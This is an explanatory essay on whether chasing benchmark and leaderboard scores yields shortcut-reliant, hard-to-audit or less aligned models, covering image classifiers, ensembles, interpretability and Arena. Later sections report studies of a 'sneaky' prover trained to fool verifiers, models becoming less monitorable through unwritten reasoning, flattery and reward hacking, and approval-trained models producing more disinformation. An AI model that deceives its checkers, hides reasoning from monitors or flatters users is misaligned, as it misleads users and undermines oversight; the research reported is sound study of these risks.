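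The more accurate networks mostly lost less accuracy when the background changed, which is evidence against the idea that high scores come from shortcuts. They were also better at guessing the class from the background alone. A network that recognises the object well can ignore a misleading background even if it has learned which class that background usually accompanies. The trend is loose, though, and comparing five networks with different architectures can't establish why it occurs.

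In a similar case to the two X-ray models, the same study by Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. On test images with random backgrounds, this network was 17 points more accurate than one trained on the original pictures. It was less accurate on the original pictures, so a leaderboard that used them would have ranked it lower. Competitors who raise their scores by improving object recognition may also reduce their models' reliance on backgrounds, but those who deliberately remove that reliance can lower their scores.

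### Accuracy and resemblance to human vision

Comparisons with people provide more worrying evidence. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game in which players revealed the parts of a picture they thought were important while a neural network tried to name the object. The game produced maps of important areas for almost 200,000 ImageNet pictures. The researchers made attribution maps for 84 networks and measured how well they correlated with the human maps, counting the agreement between groups of people as 100%.

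DenseNet121, an older network, matched people most closely, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match tended to get worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, matched people at 22%, about the same as a version of BagNet with 63% accuracy. The trend also appeared with maps from a smaller game in which people played both roles, so the network partner in the larger game can't fully explain it.

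Fel and colleagues then tested how people and networks use these areas. They showed 199 people pictures with varying amounts of the important area visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. More accurate networks again tended to be less like people in how their accuracy grew as more of the area became visible.

Networks may have come to match people less closely either because they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet or because they have become better than people at the task. Fel and colleagues consider the two equally likely. There are also reasons to doubt the measure. A single average map, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture, matched people at least as well as half of the networks did. In the animal experiment, the network closest to people was BagNet, which only uses small patches of the picture, although people presumably use more than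 that to recognise an animal.

The study is more persuasive in showing that accuracy and resemblance to people don't have to conflict. Fel and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for differences between a network's attribution map and the human one. For a vision transformer, this raised the match from 28.7% to 72.6% and ImageNet accuracy by about 4%. The network also became more like people in the animal experiment, which the penalty didn't target. A smaller network, EfficientNetB0, came much closer to people with almost no change in accuracy. A competitor could therefore use this technique to gain points, provided somebody had collected human maps for the contest's images.

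Two members of that team later co-wrote *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which analysed how well the activity inside a network predicts the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. On an established public benchmark, the predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worsened at higher accuracies. At the peak, the best networks explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. In a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019.

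Linsley and colleagues looked for design choices that could explain the decline. They split the networks into two groups at the point where the trend reversed and estimated how much architecture, number of layers, number of parameters, image size and training data contributed to the match in each group. Among the less accurate networks, the match was related to both ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data. None of the design choices explained the differences in match among the more accurate networks.

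That doesn't rule out an effect from the usual score-raising techniques. In this analysis, "training recipe" meant whether a network had learned from ImageNet alone or also from much larger collections, so the analysis didn't test augmentation, regularisation or length of training. An effect could also be too small or inconsistent to detect. Linsley and colleagues give examples of networks that use watermarks and backgrounds, but the neural data can't distinguish such shortcuts from useful features that monkeys don't use.

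### The case for competitions

The people who run competitions have a good answer to some of these criticisms. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by Kaggle staff, argues that contests test models more rigorously than fixed benchmarks do. Hundreds of teams work on a new task at the same time, before its answers can spread into training data. The organiser can run their code on hidden data without a network connection. With so many people looking for an advantage, someone soon finds any flaw in the data, and the organiser can correct it for everyone.

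One example of success outside the test is a contest on predicting how quickly mRNA, the molecule used in some vaccines, breaks down. Competitors improved on the best earlier predictions by 25% within four weeks. The organisers then confirmed that the models also worked on molecules much longer than any in the contest's data.

The same paper contains some of the best evidence that competition rewards shortcuts. Sculley and colleagues write that teams will exploit, knowingly or not, "anything that gives an advantage on the leaderboard". In a contest to find signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could predict the labels from the timestamps. In medical contests, the scanner model was sometimes correlated with disease, and some skin photographs had a hand-drawn circle around the worrying spot.

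Sculley and colleagues classify these as leaks, meaning information that a model shouldn't have had. A timestamp is an obvious leak because it has no use outside the contest. The scanner's model is harder to classify, since a hospital's own data might contain the same correlation for years. Public scrutiny should work well against clues that give nearly perfect answers, but it is less likely to expose one that adds two points, because a gain of that size looks like ordinary progress.

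RSNA's *AI Challenges Fuel Innovation Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) defends contests on the grounds that they have produced large annotated datasets from several countries and open code from the leading teams, and have brought new researchers into the field. The team that came third among more than 700 entries in a 2017 contest on estimating children's bone age tested its model at its own hospital in Brazil. The contest's data came from the United States. The article describes the Brazilian results as favourable but gives no figures.

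Two former competitors interviewed for the article were disappointed that medical AI hadn't progressed further. Ian Pan, who won one of the contests, blames barriers to implementation and the models' narrow tasks, but doesn't mention shortcuts. The benefits that RSNA lists are real even if a particular winner turns out to be fragile, because other researchers can retrain or test the models on the published data. But these benefits support holding contests more strongly than they support installing the winning model in a hospital.

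### Rules that would change the winner

Organisers already have several ways to keep answers from leaking. In CAFA 5, a Kaggle contest on the functions of proteins, 1,625 teams submitted their predictions before laboratories determined the test answers over the following months. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted programs for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime. Such rules make memorising the test impossible, and new data also expose shortcuts that stop working over time. But they wouldn't expose the X-ray model's shortcut if the new scans came from the same hospital, because its scanner would leave the same mark.

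A hidden test set from another hospital would rank the lungs-only model first. If only a share $q$ of the test X-rays came from the second hospital, the mark-reading model would score $94 - 14q$ per cent and the lungs-only model would stay at 92%, so the order would reverse once $q$ exceeded one seventh, or about 14%. Reporting each hospital separately and ranking by the worst result would be more dependable, since it compares 92% with 80% directly. The external set could be fairly small, because with 300 X-rays from the second hospital the standard error of that 12-point gap would be only 2.8 points.

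Organisers would have to withhold feedback on the external set, or competitors could tune to it. The external set also wouldn't expose a shortcut that both hospitals share, such as the chest drains that reveal a treated lung. The Chagas challenge came close to this design, with two hidden datasets on which teams got no feedback during the contest. On ELSA-Brasil, the winner found fewer infected people than the seventh-placed entry. The gap was small, but it suggests the choice of test set can change which model wins.

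A less expensive rule would treat all entries within two standard errors of the best as tied, then rank those by a stress test, for example on images with the scanner marks erased or the colours shifted. The winner would not do measurably worse on the original task, and competitors would have a reason to look for shortcuts in their own models. The organiser would need to tell teams the kind of test in advance but withhold the exact alterations, since teams could otherwise train on those and leave their models' other shortcuts in place.

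## Whether high-scoring systems are harder to audit

An organiser's stress test can reveal only the shortcuts that somebody already suspects. Finding the others takes an audit. Models differ in auditability, which is how feasible it is for an outsider to find out why a system gives its outputs. An explanation may take too long to compute, cost too much or be too hard for a person to understand. Combining neural networks into an ensemble mostly adds to the time and money an explanation takes, although ensembles have a reputation for being especially opaque. The best evidence that optimising for a score can make a system harder to understand comes from language models trained only to give correct answers.

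### When an explanation is hard to compute

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare the difficulty of explaining an ensemble with that of explaining its members. One kind of explanation they study is a sufficient reason, a set of input features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, a set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason if

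$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where $x_S$ keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and $z_{\bar{S}}$ supplies any values for the rest.

Suppose three simple models decide by majority vote whether a mole is cancerous. One votes "cancer" if the mole is dark, another if its border is ragged and the third if it is wide. If a mole has all three features, its darkness and ragged border together are a sufficient reason for the result, because they guarantee two votes whatever its width. Darkness alone is not sufficient, because a dark, narrow mole with a smooth border would get only one vote.

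An auditor can quickly check a proposed reason for a single decision tree's prediction by following every branch that fits the fixed features and seeing whether they all end in the same answer. A linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, is just as easy to check. The auditor sets each free feature to the value least favourable to the prediction and sees whether the prediction changes. In an ensemble, a value that moves one member away from the prediction may move another towards it, so the auditor can't choose the worst value for each feature separately.

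Bassan and colleagues show that checking whether a reason is sufficient is coNP-complete for ensembles of trees or linear models. A single counterexample quickly proves a reason insufficient, but there is no known method that always finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in a reasonable time. Such a method would settle the P versus NP problem.

An ensemble of just two linear models can be hard to audit. Suppose each feature is either present or absent and has a weight. One model votes "yes" when the weights of the present features total at least $T$, and the other votes "yes" when they total at most $T$. If a tie counts as "no", the ensemble outputs "yes" only when the total is exactly $T$. To confirm that it always outputs "no", an auditor has to show that no combination of weights adds up to $T$, which is the subset-sum problem. With 50 features, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations.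 Faster methods exist when the weights are small whole numbers, so the hard cases need weights with many digits.

Tree ensembles are easier to audit if they contain few trees. If each of $k$ trees has at most $m$ leaves, an auditor can check every combination of one leaf per tree for compatibility in roughly $m^k$ steps. Three trees with ten leaves each need about 1,000 steps, but 100 such trees would need $10^{100}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise developers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones, but competitors who use LightGBM and similar libraries usually do the opposite.

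This table shows how hard it is to check a sufficient reason in the worst case:

| Members | One model | Two models | Many models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| Linear models | Quick | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The last row suggests that ensembling is not what makes a winning entry impossible to explain, contrary to a popular claim. Anyone can quickly turn an ensemble of neural networks into one larger network by placing the members side by side and adding a layer that combines their outputs, so explaining the ensemble can't belong to a harder class of problem than explaining a single network. In image and text contests, where nearly every entry is a neural network, submitting one network instead of ten does not make exact explanations feasible.

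These results also concern the worst case and a very strict kind of explanation. Logic solvers can often explain real tree ensembles, even though no method is fast on all of them. A sufficient reason for an image's classification must also hold whatever the remaining pixels show, including patterns no camera would record. Most tests of feature reliance are much less demanding. An auditor can check whether erasing a hospital's mark from an image changes the diagnosis by running the model twice, which is easy for any model a hospital can use.

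### The cost of running an audit

An ensemble takes more computation to audit, even when it is no harder to explain in theory. The winner of the 2020 melanoma contest makes 720 predictions per diagnosis, so DeGrave and colleagues audited an imitation that makes 24. Their colour test would have been feasible on the original. Comparing 20,260 images before and after one colour shift takes about 29 million predictions with the full model and 1 million with the imitation. At 500 predictions a second, that is 16 hours instead of 32 minutes. Training a generator of counterfactual images takes far more computation, because each step requires the classifier's response to each new picture and the gradient of that response.

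In the easier audit, the three-network imitation responded to a pink tint, but nobody has shown that the 90-network contest winner does. Averaging 90 networks instead of three could have weakened that response or added cues that the three networks don't use.

Only ensembling and TTA multiply running time in this way. A new training recipe, pseudo-labelling or fine-tuning doesn't change how long a network takes to run. Pseudo-labelling may still make a shortcut harder to trace to its origin, since the auditor also has to examine the model that supplied the labels.

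Contests can also make audits easier. DeGrave and colleagues could imitate the melanoma winner because they had its training data and settings, and Rajpurkar and colleagues could retest the CheXpert entries because the organisers had collected working code. Developers outside contests often publish none of these, and outsiders can audit a large ensemble with public code more easily than a single network they can't run.

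### Auditing a simpler copy

In distillation, a developer trains a single network to reproduce an ensemble's output probabilities, then uses it in place of the ensemble. The single network takes less compute to run and less work to audit, but an audit of it is informative about the ensemble only if the two use the same features.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory gives some reason to expect that a distilled network inherits shortcuts from the ensemble it is trained to copy. In the theory, the network can learn the features that the ensemble's members learned between them, because the ensemble's probabilities carry more information than labels. If the ensemble rates a picture as 90% "car" and 10% "cat", the network learns that the picture contains something cat-like, which the label "car" would not reveal. The same process should pass on shortcuts.

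However, the copy can learn how the ensemble weighs its features only from images on which those features disagree. The earlier ensemble's score was $c + \tfrac{2}{5}(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5)$, where $c$ is the core feature and the others are shortcuts. If all six features agree on every image used for distillation, the ensemble's score on those images is always $+3$ or $-3$. A copy that computes either $3c$ or $3s_1$ reproduces those scores perfectly. An auditor who examined the $3c$ copy would find no shortcuts, although the ensemble uses five.

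ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, had the same problem. According to *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020), the news organisation found a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS must depend on race or on stand-ins for it. Dong and Rudin object that another model might reproduce the scores equally well without using race, in which case neither model would show what COMPAS itself uses.

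Carter and colleagues found that the few pixels that were enough for one ResNet-18 to classify an image rarely worked for another, although the two had the same architecture and similar accuracy on full images. Agreement between models on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that they rely on the same features. The experiment doesn't measure what distillation preserves, because neither network was a distilled copy of the other.

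An auditor can test a copy of the ensemble by altering images, for example by erasing a mark or shifting the colours, and checking that the copy's outputs change by as much as the ensemble's. This takes only a few runs of the ensemble per image. It is simpler to deploy the copy, because the audit then covers the model used on patients.

### Whether a high score requires an opaque model

Competitors could avoid much of this trouble if simple models performed as well as complicated ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful, named features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as neural networks and random forests, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression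 or a short list of rules.

The usual example is the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which used data from the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked teams to build a complicated black-box model and explain how it worked. One team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, use the episode to ask whether developers elsewhere also build black boxes they don't need. Rudin was a member of that team. Simple models do best on tabular data such as credit records, so the example is better evidence that black boxes are unnecessary for lending than for X-rays.

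Dong and Rudin's experiments address a related question, which is how much the features can vary among models that are almost equally accurate. They collect every model $f$ of a given type whose loss satisfies

$$L(f) \le (1+\epsilon)\,L(f^\ast),$$

where $f^\ast$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For each one, they scramble one feature at a time and divide the new loss by the old. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature.

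Dong and Rudin applied this to the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida, with reoffending within two years as the outcome. Among the good logistic regression models, the ratio for race ranged from 1 to about 1.05, so some of them did not rely on race at all. The ratio for prior convictions reached about 1.13, and models that relied less on prior convictions tended to rely more on race. Because the models predicted reoffending, the experiment doesn't show whether a model could reproduce COMPAS scores without race. A model that doesn't rely on race can still reflect discrimination. Dong and Rudin describe a hypothetical case in which courts convict Black people more readily, so a model that uses prior convictions would carry over that bias.

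In another experiment, the researchers predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop. They distrusted one survey answer, whether the driver had somewhere urgent to be, and found a model that reduced the ratio for that answer from 1.10 to 1.06. Its loss was about 3% higher than the best model's. A company might gladly accept that increase for more dependable inputs, but the same choice could drop a competitor many places on a leaderboard scored by that loss.

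Dong and Rudin extended the method to photographs of cats and dogs. They sampled 417 nearly equivalent classifiers, all linear models built on features from the same pretrained network, and altered a picture to make it more dog-like according to each of four representative classifiers. For two of them, the changes added something like a dog's head in the air above the animal, and for the other two, they added an eye. A simple final stage therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can predict what a classifier responds to.

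On raw images, interpretable models can be much less accurate than other models. In Medeiros's experiments without TTA, a small CNN beat logistic regression by 37 points on colon tissue and 20 on blood cells. Logistic regression on pixels doesn't represent interpretable models well, since a single pixel means little to a doctor, and researchers have designed more interpretable neural networks for images. One of these, BagNet, uses small patches, which makes its decisions easier to trace, but it was also far less accurate than the best network in Fel and colleagues' comparison.

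Results from the Chagas challenge suggest that such a gap may not last when the patients change. The organisers' ECGFounder model based its predictions on scores for named heart diagnoses. A cardiologist can at least read those scores, although a neural network produced them. The model found far fewer infected people than the winning entry on REDS-II, but about as many on ELSA-Brasil. This is only one comparison, and both models did poorly on ELSA-Brasil. Still, a contest scored on REDS-II would have rejected the more readable model because of a gap that disappeared on ELSA-Brasil.

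Leaderboards may favour opaque models even when they score only trivially higher, because rankings reflect every fraction of a point but not how readable a model is. Organisers who already treat statistically indistinguishable entries as tied could rank the easiest one to audit first.

### Correct answers that people can't check

Unlike an image classifier, a language model can write out its reasoning for an auditor to read, but this helps only if people can follow the text. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this property legibility and measure it by how well people with limited time can judge whether a solution is correct.

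In one study, researchers trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only the final answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions became very different from human ones and harder for people to evaluate. The starting model's solutions were more often wrong but easier to check, because it had seen many human-written derivations. A benchmark that grades only final answers measures the same thing as this reward, so developers who train for one risk the same loss of legibility.

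The remedy in the study is a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as correct. In its "helpful" role, these solutions must be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, they must be wrong. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, which makes it harder to fool.

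Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the training used only a small model as the judge. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same procedure produces a model that is better at deceiving people. The method requires problems with known answers. The legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

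Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid most of the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it learns to write checkable solutions. They train a solver only to get correct answers, and a separate translator to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. On school mathematics, the solver scored 57.0%, the translated solutions 56.9%, and their version of the older method 22.3%. They note that their version wrote its proof without reasoning first, which may explain part of its low score. The result shows that checkable solutions need not be less accurate, but Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

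Neither method reveals how a model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which describes the model's own reasoning. A translator always separates the two, because a different model writes the argument after the answer is settled. A valid proof may be enough for a mathematics problem, but if a persuasive justification for a medical diagnosis omitted the scanner's mark, it would conceal what an auditor is looking for.

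Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey links the change to growing capability in general. More capable models tend to have higher scores, but nobody has shown that training for benchmark scores causes the change.

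### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's text omits part of its reasoning, an auditor can try to read the activity inside the network. Researchers long hoped to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main focus from that goal to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

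Translating internal activity into text has proved more practical. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives a list of numbers $h$ from inside the model under study and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers, producing an estimate $\hat{h}$. Both improve by making the estimate more accurate, and the researchers measure success by

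$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity. A score of 0 means that the description is no more useful than the average, and 1 means perfect recovery. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a fair amount.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included a case that closely resembles the discovery of a shortcut. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Like counterfactual images, the method pointed to a cue that nobody had listed in advance.

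The descriptions can also contain false details. When a text mentions a royal dynasty, for instance, a description may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and confirm them in other ways. In one test, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into internal activity and fed that into the model, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. The method helped AI agents find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, which is a more direct test of the method's value for audits. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says the tools aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

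Some evidence suggests that improving a network's performance can make it easier to interpret. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits InceptionV1, an older image network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had a recognisable function. After architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to also only partly explains why a network made a particular decision.

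All these methods need access to a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can use the technique on those. For a proprietary model at the top of a leaderboard, outsiders can audit only what its developer lets them see.

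## Whether optimising for scores makes models less aligned

People call a language model misaligned when it doesn't act as its developers and users intend. Optimising for a score could cause this by teaching a model to please the people who judge its answers instead of informing them. It could teach reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. These habits could also spread to situations where nobody is keeping score. An image classifier that relies on a hospital's mark is unreliable, but it does none of these things, so the claim that leaderboards make models less aligned needs separate evidence.

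The evidence on whether optimising for scores makes models less aligned is uneven. Votes depend on more than the quality of an answer, and training on an alignment test can raise a model's score without making it much safer outside the test. Experimental results differ on how far reward hacking spreads, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of a public ranking.

### What competing for approval selects

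Suppose a developer has a model write two answers to each question, asks judges to pick one, and trains the model on the winners. Let $p$ be the share of answers with some trait, such as flattery, and let $w$ be the probability that an answer with the trait beats one without it. If the trait appears independently in the two answers, its share among the winners is

$$p' = p + p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

If 5% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these beat non-flattering answers 60% of the time, about 6% of the winning answers will be flattering. If each new model flatters as often as the previous round's winners, the share rises to 6% after one round and 25% after ten.

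The formula also applies to good traits. If judges can recognise and dislike false claims, $w$ is below 0.5 and competition makes false claims rarer. Competing for approval is harmful mainly when judges like something that is bad for them or can't see what is wrong with an answer.

### How style and flattery affect votes

The best-known ranking by votes is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

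$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The published scores are a rescaled logarithm of these strengths. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Users may vote for an answer because it is longer or better formatted. To correct for this, the ranking's organisers add style to the model. If $\beta$ is the logarithm of a model's strength and $z$ measures a feature of its answer, such as length, then

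$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B).$$

The votes determine both $\gamma$ and the strengths. If $\gamma$ were 0.3 and two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer than the other would win 57% of the time.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the ranking, published a version that controlled for length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The order near the top changed, so style had been affecting it. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with a version of GPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-405B climbed to third.

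The correction can't show how much of that effect was undeserved. A longer answer may contain more useful information, in which case controlling for length removes credit for substance. The effect of style also varies by setting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to uncorrected votes in August 2025 while the organisers studied this. In May 2026, they found two more biases in votes from a new kind of comparison made mid-conversation. Users favoured the answer on the left, which can't reflect quality, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier replies.

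Outside Arena, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic response to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a deployed model worse, though the approval came from OpenAI's users rather than a leaderboard.

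### Private variants and selective publication

A developer can also win more votes without training on them, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the most popular. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

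The best variant's score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so even the larger gap could be partly chance.

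Arena and its critics disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replies that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

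A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. For 27 variants with only 1,000 votes each, the average excess is about 22 points. That is enough to pass several rivals where scores are close together, but far less than 100 points.

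But new votes remove only the effect of luck. If a variant wins because voters really prefer it, its lead will last. Arena considers this a benefit because the ranking then helps developers find their best models, but whether it is depends on why voters prefer the variant. A model that gives clearer explanations and a model that flatters its users could both win this way, and more votes from the same kind of user wouldn't distinguish between them. In a related complaint, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Arena's first response to the paper didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner.

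Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has since become a business, and the investment research firm Sacra estimates that Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. Sacra infers that the early customers were mainly leading AI laboratories and large enterprises, so Arena probably earns much of its income from companies it ranks.

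### Training on the leaderboard's own questions

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. The data are useful partly because some questions recur. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

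To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples but with different shares from Arena. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
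|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, because the win rate more than doubled while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. But a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to whether the model gives better answers in conversation. Training on real users' questions should help the model answer similar ones, and some of that improvement may be useful to those users.

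Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't establish a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and human rankings, but that figure covers existing models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question. In a later study, Arena also found that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do.

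The experiment shows that a developer with Arena's data could probably raise its model's score considerably, but not that the model would become less honest as a result. Researchers could find out with little extra work by testing the same three models for flattery and false claims.

### The Llama 4 episode and the current rules

Meta's Llama 4 became a public example of tuning for votes in April 2025. Meta had tested one version on the leaderboard and released another. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, added the released version to the ranking and changed their rules.

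Arena's rules now make such a substitution harder. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026) limits the ranking to models that are publicly available or soon will be. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If a model has collected votes anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

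Arena still lets developers test several variants in private and gives the results only to them. It also shares conversations from those tests to help developers improve their models. The rules therefore deal fairly well with lucky scores and swapped models, but developers can still choose whichever variant voters like most.

In July 2026, Arena also introduced a version of its ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, based on labels for more than 2 million claims from real conversations. Accuracy has a default weight of 25%, which Arena says makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first. However, users had to switch this version on at its launch, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). A developer who cares about the headline ranking therefore still has more reason to pursue votes than accuracy.

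### Simulated customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on competition for approval. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. For each product, candidate or story, the audience compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages.

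GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems, such as claims that contradicted the product description. This table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback, in per cent:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
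| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

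The gains in approval were modest. The trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of direct comparisons with the untrained model, where 50% would be a tie. The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported in El and Zou's abstract come from different training runs. In the run with the 14.0% rise, sales gained 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also come from different runs.

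Percentage increases make some very small changes look large. El and Zou tested on 1,024 products, so if each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches, from 9 to 13, which could easily be due to chance. They ran the checks three times and got similar results, which shows that GPT-4o's judgements were consistent but not how much the results would vary with other products. The rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is the only increase in the table that is clearly too large to be due to chance.

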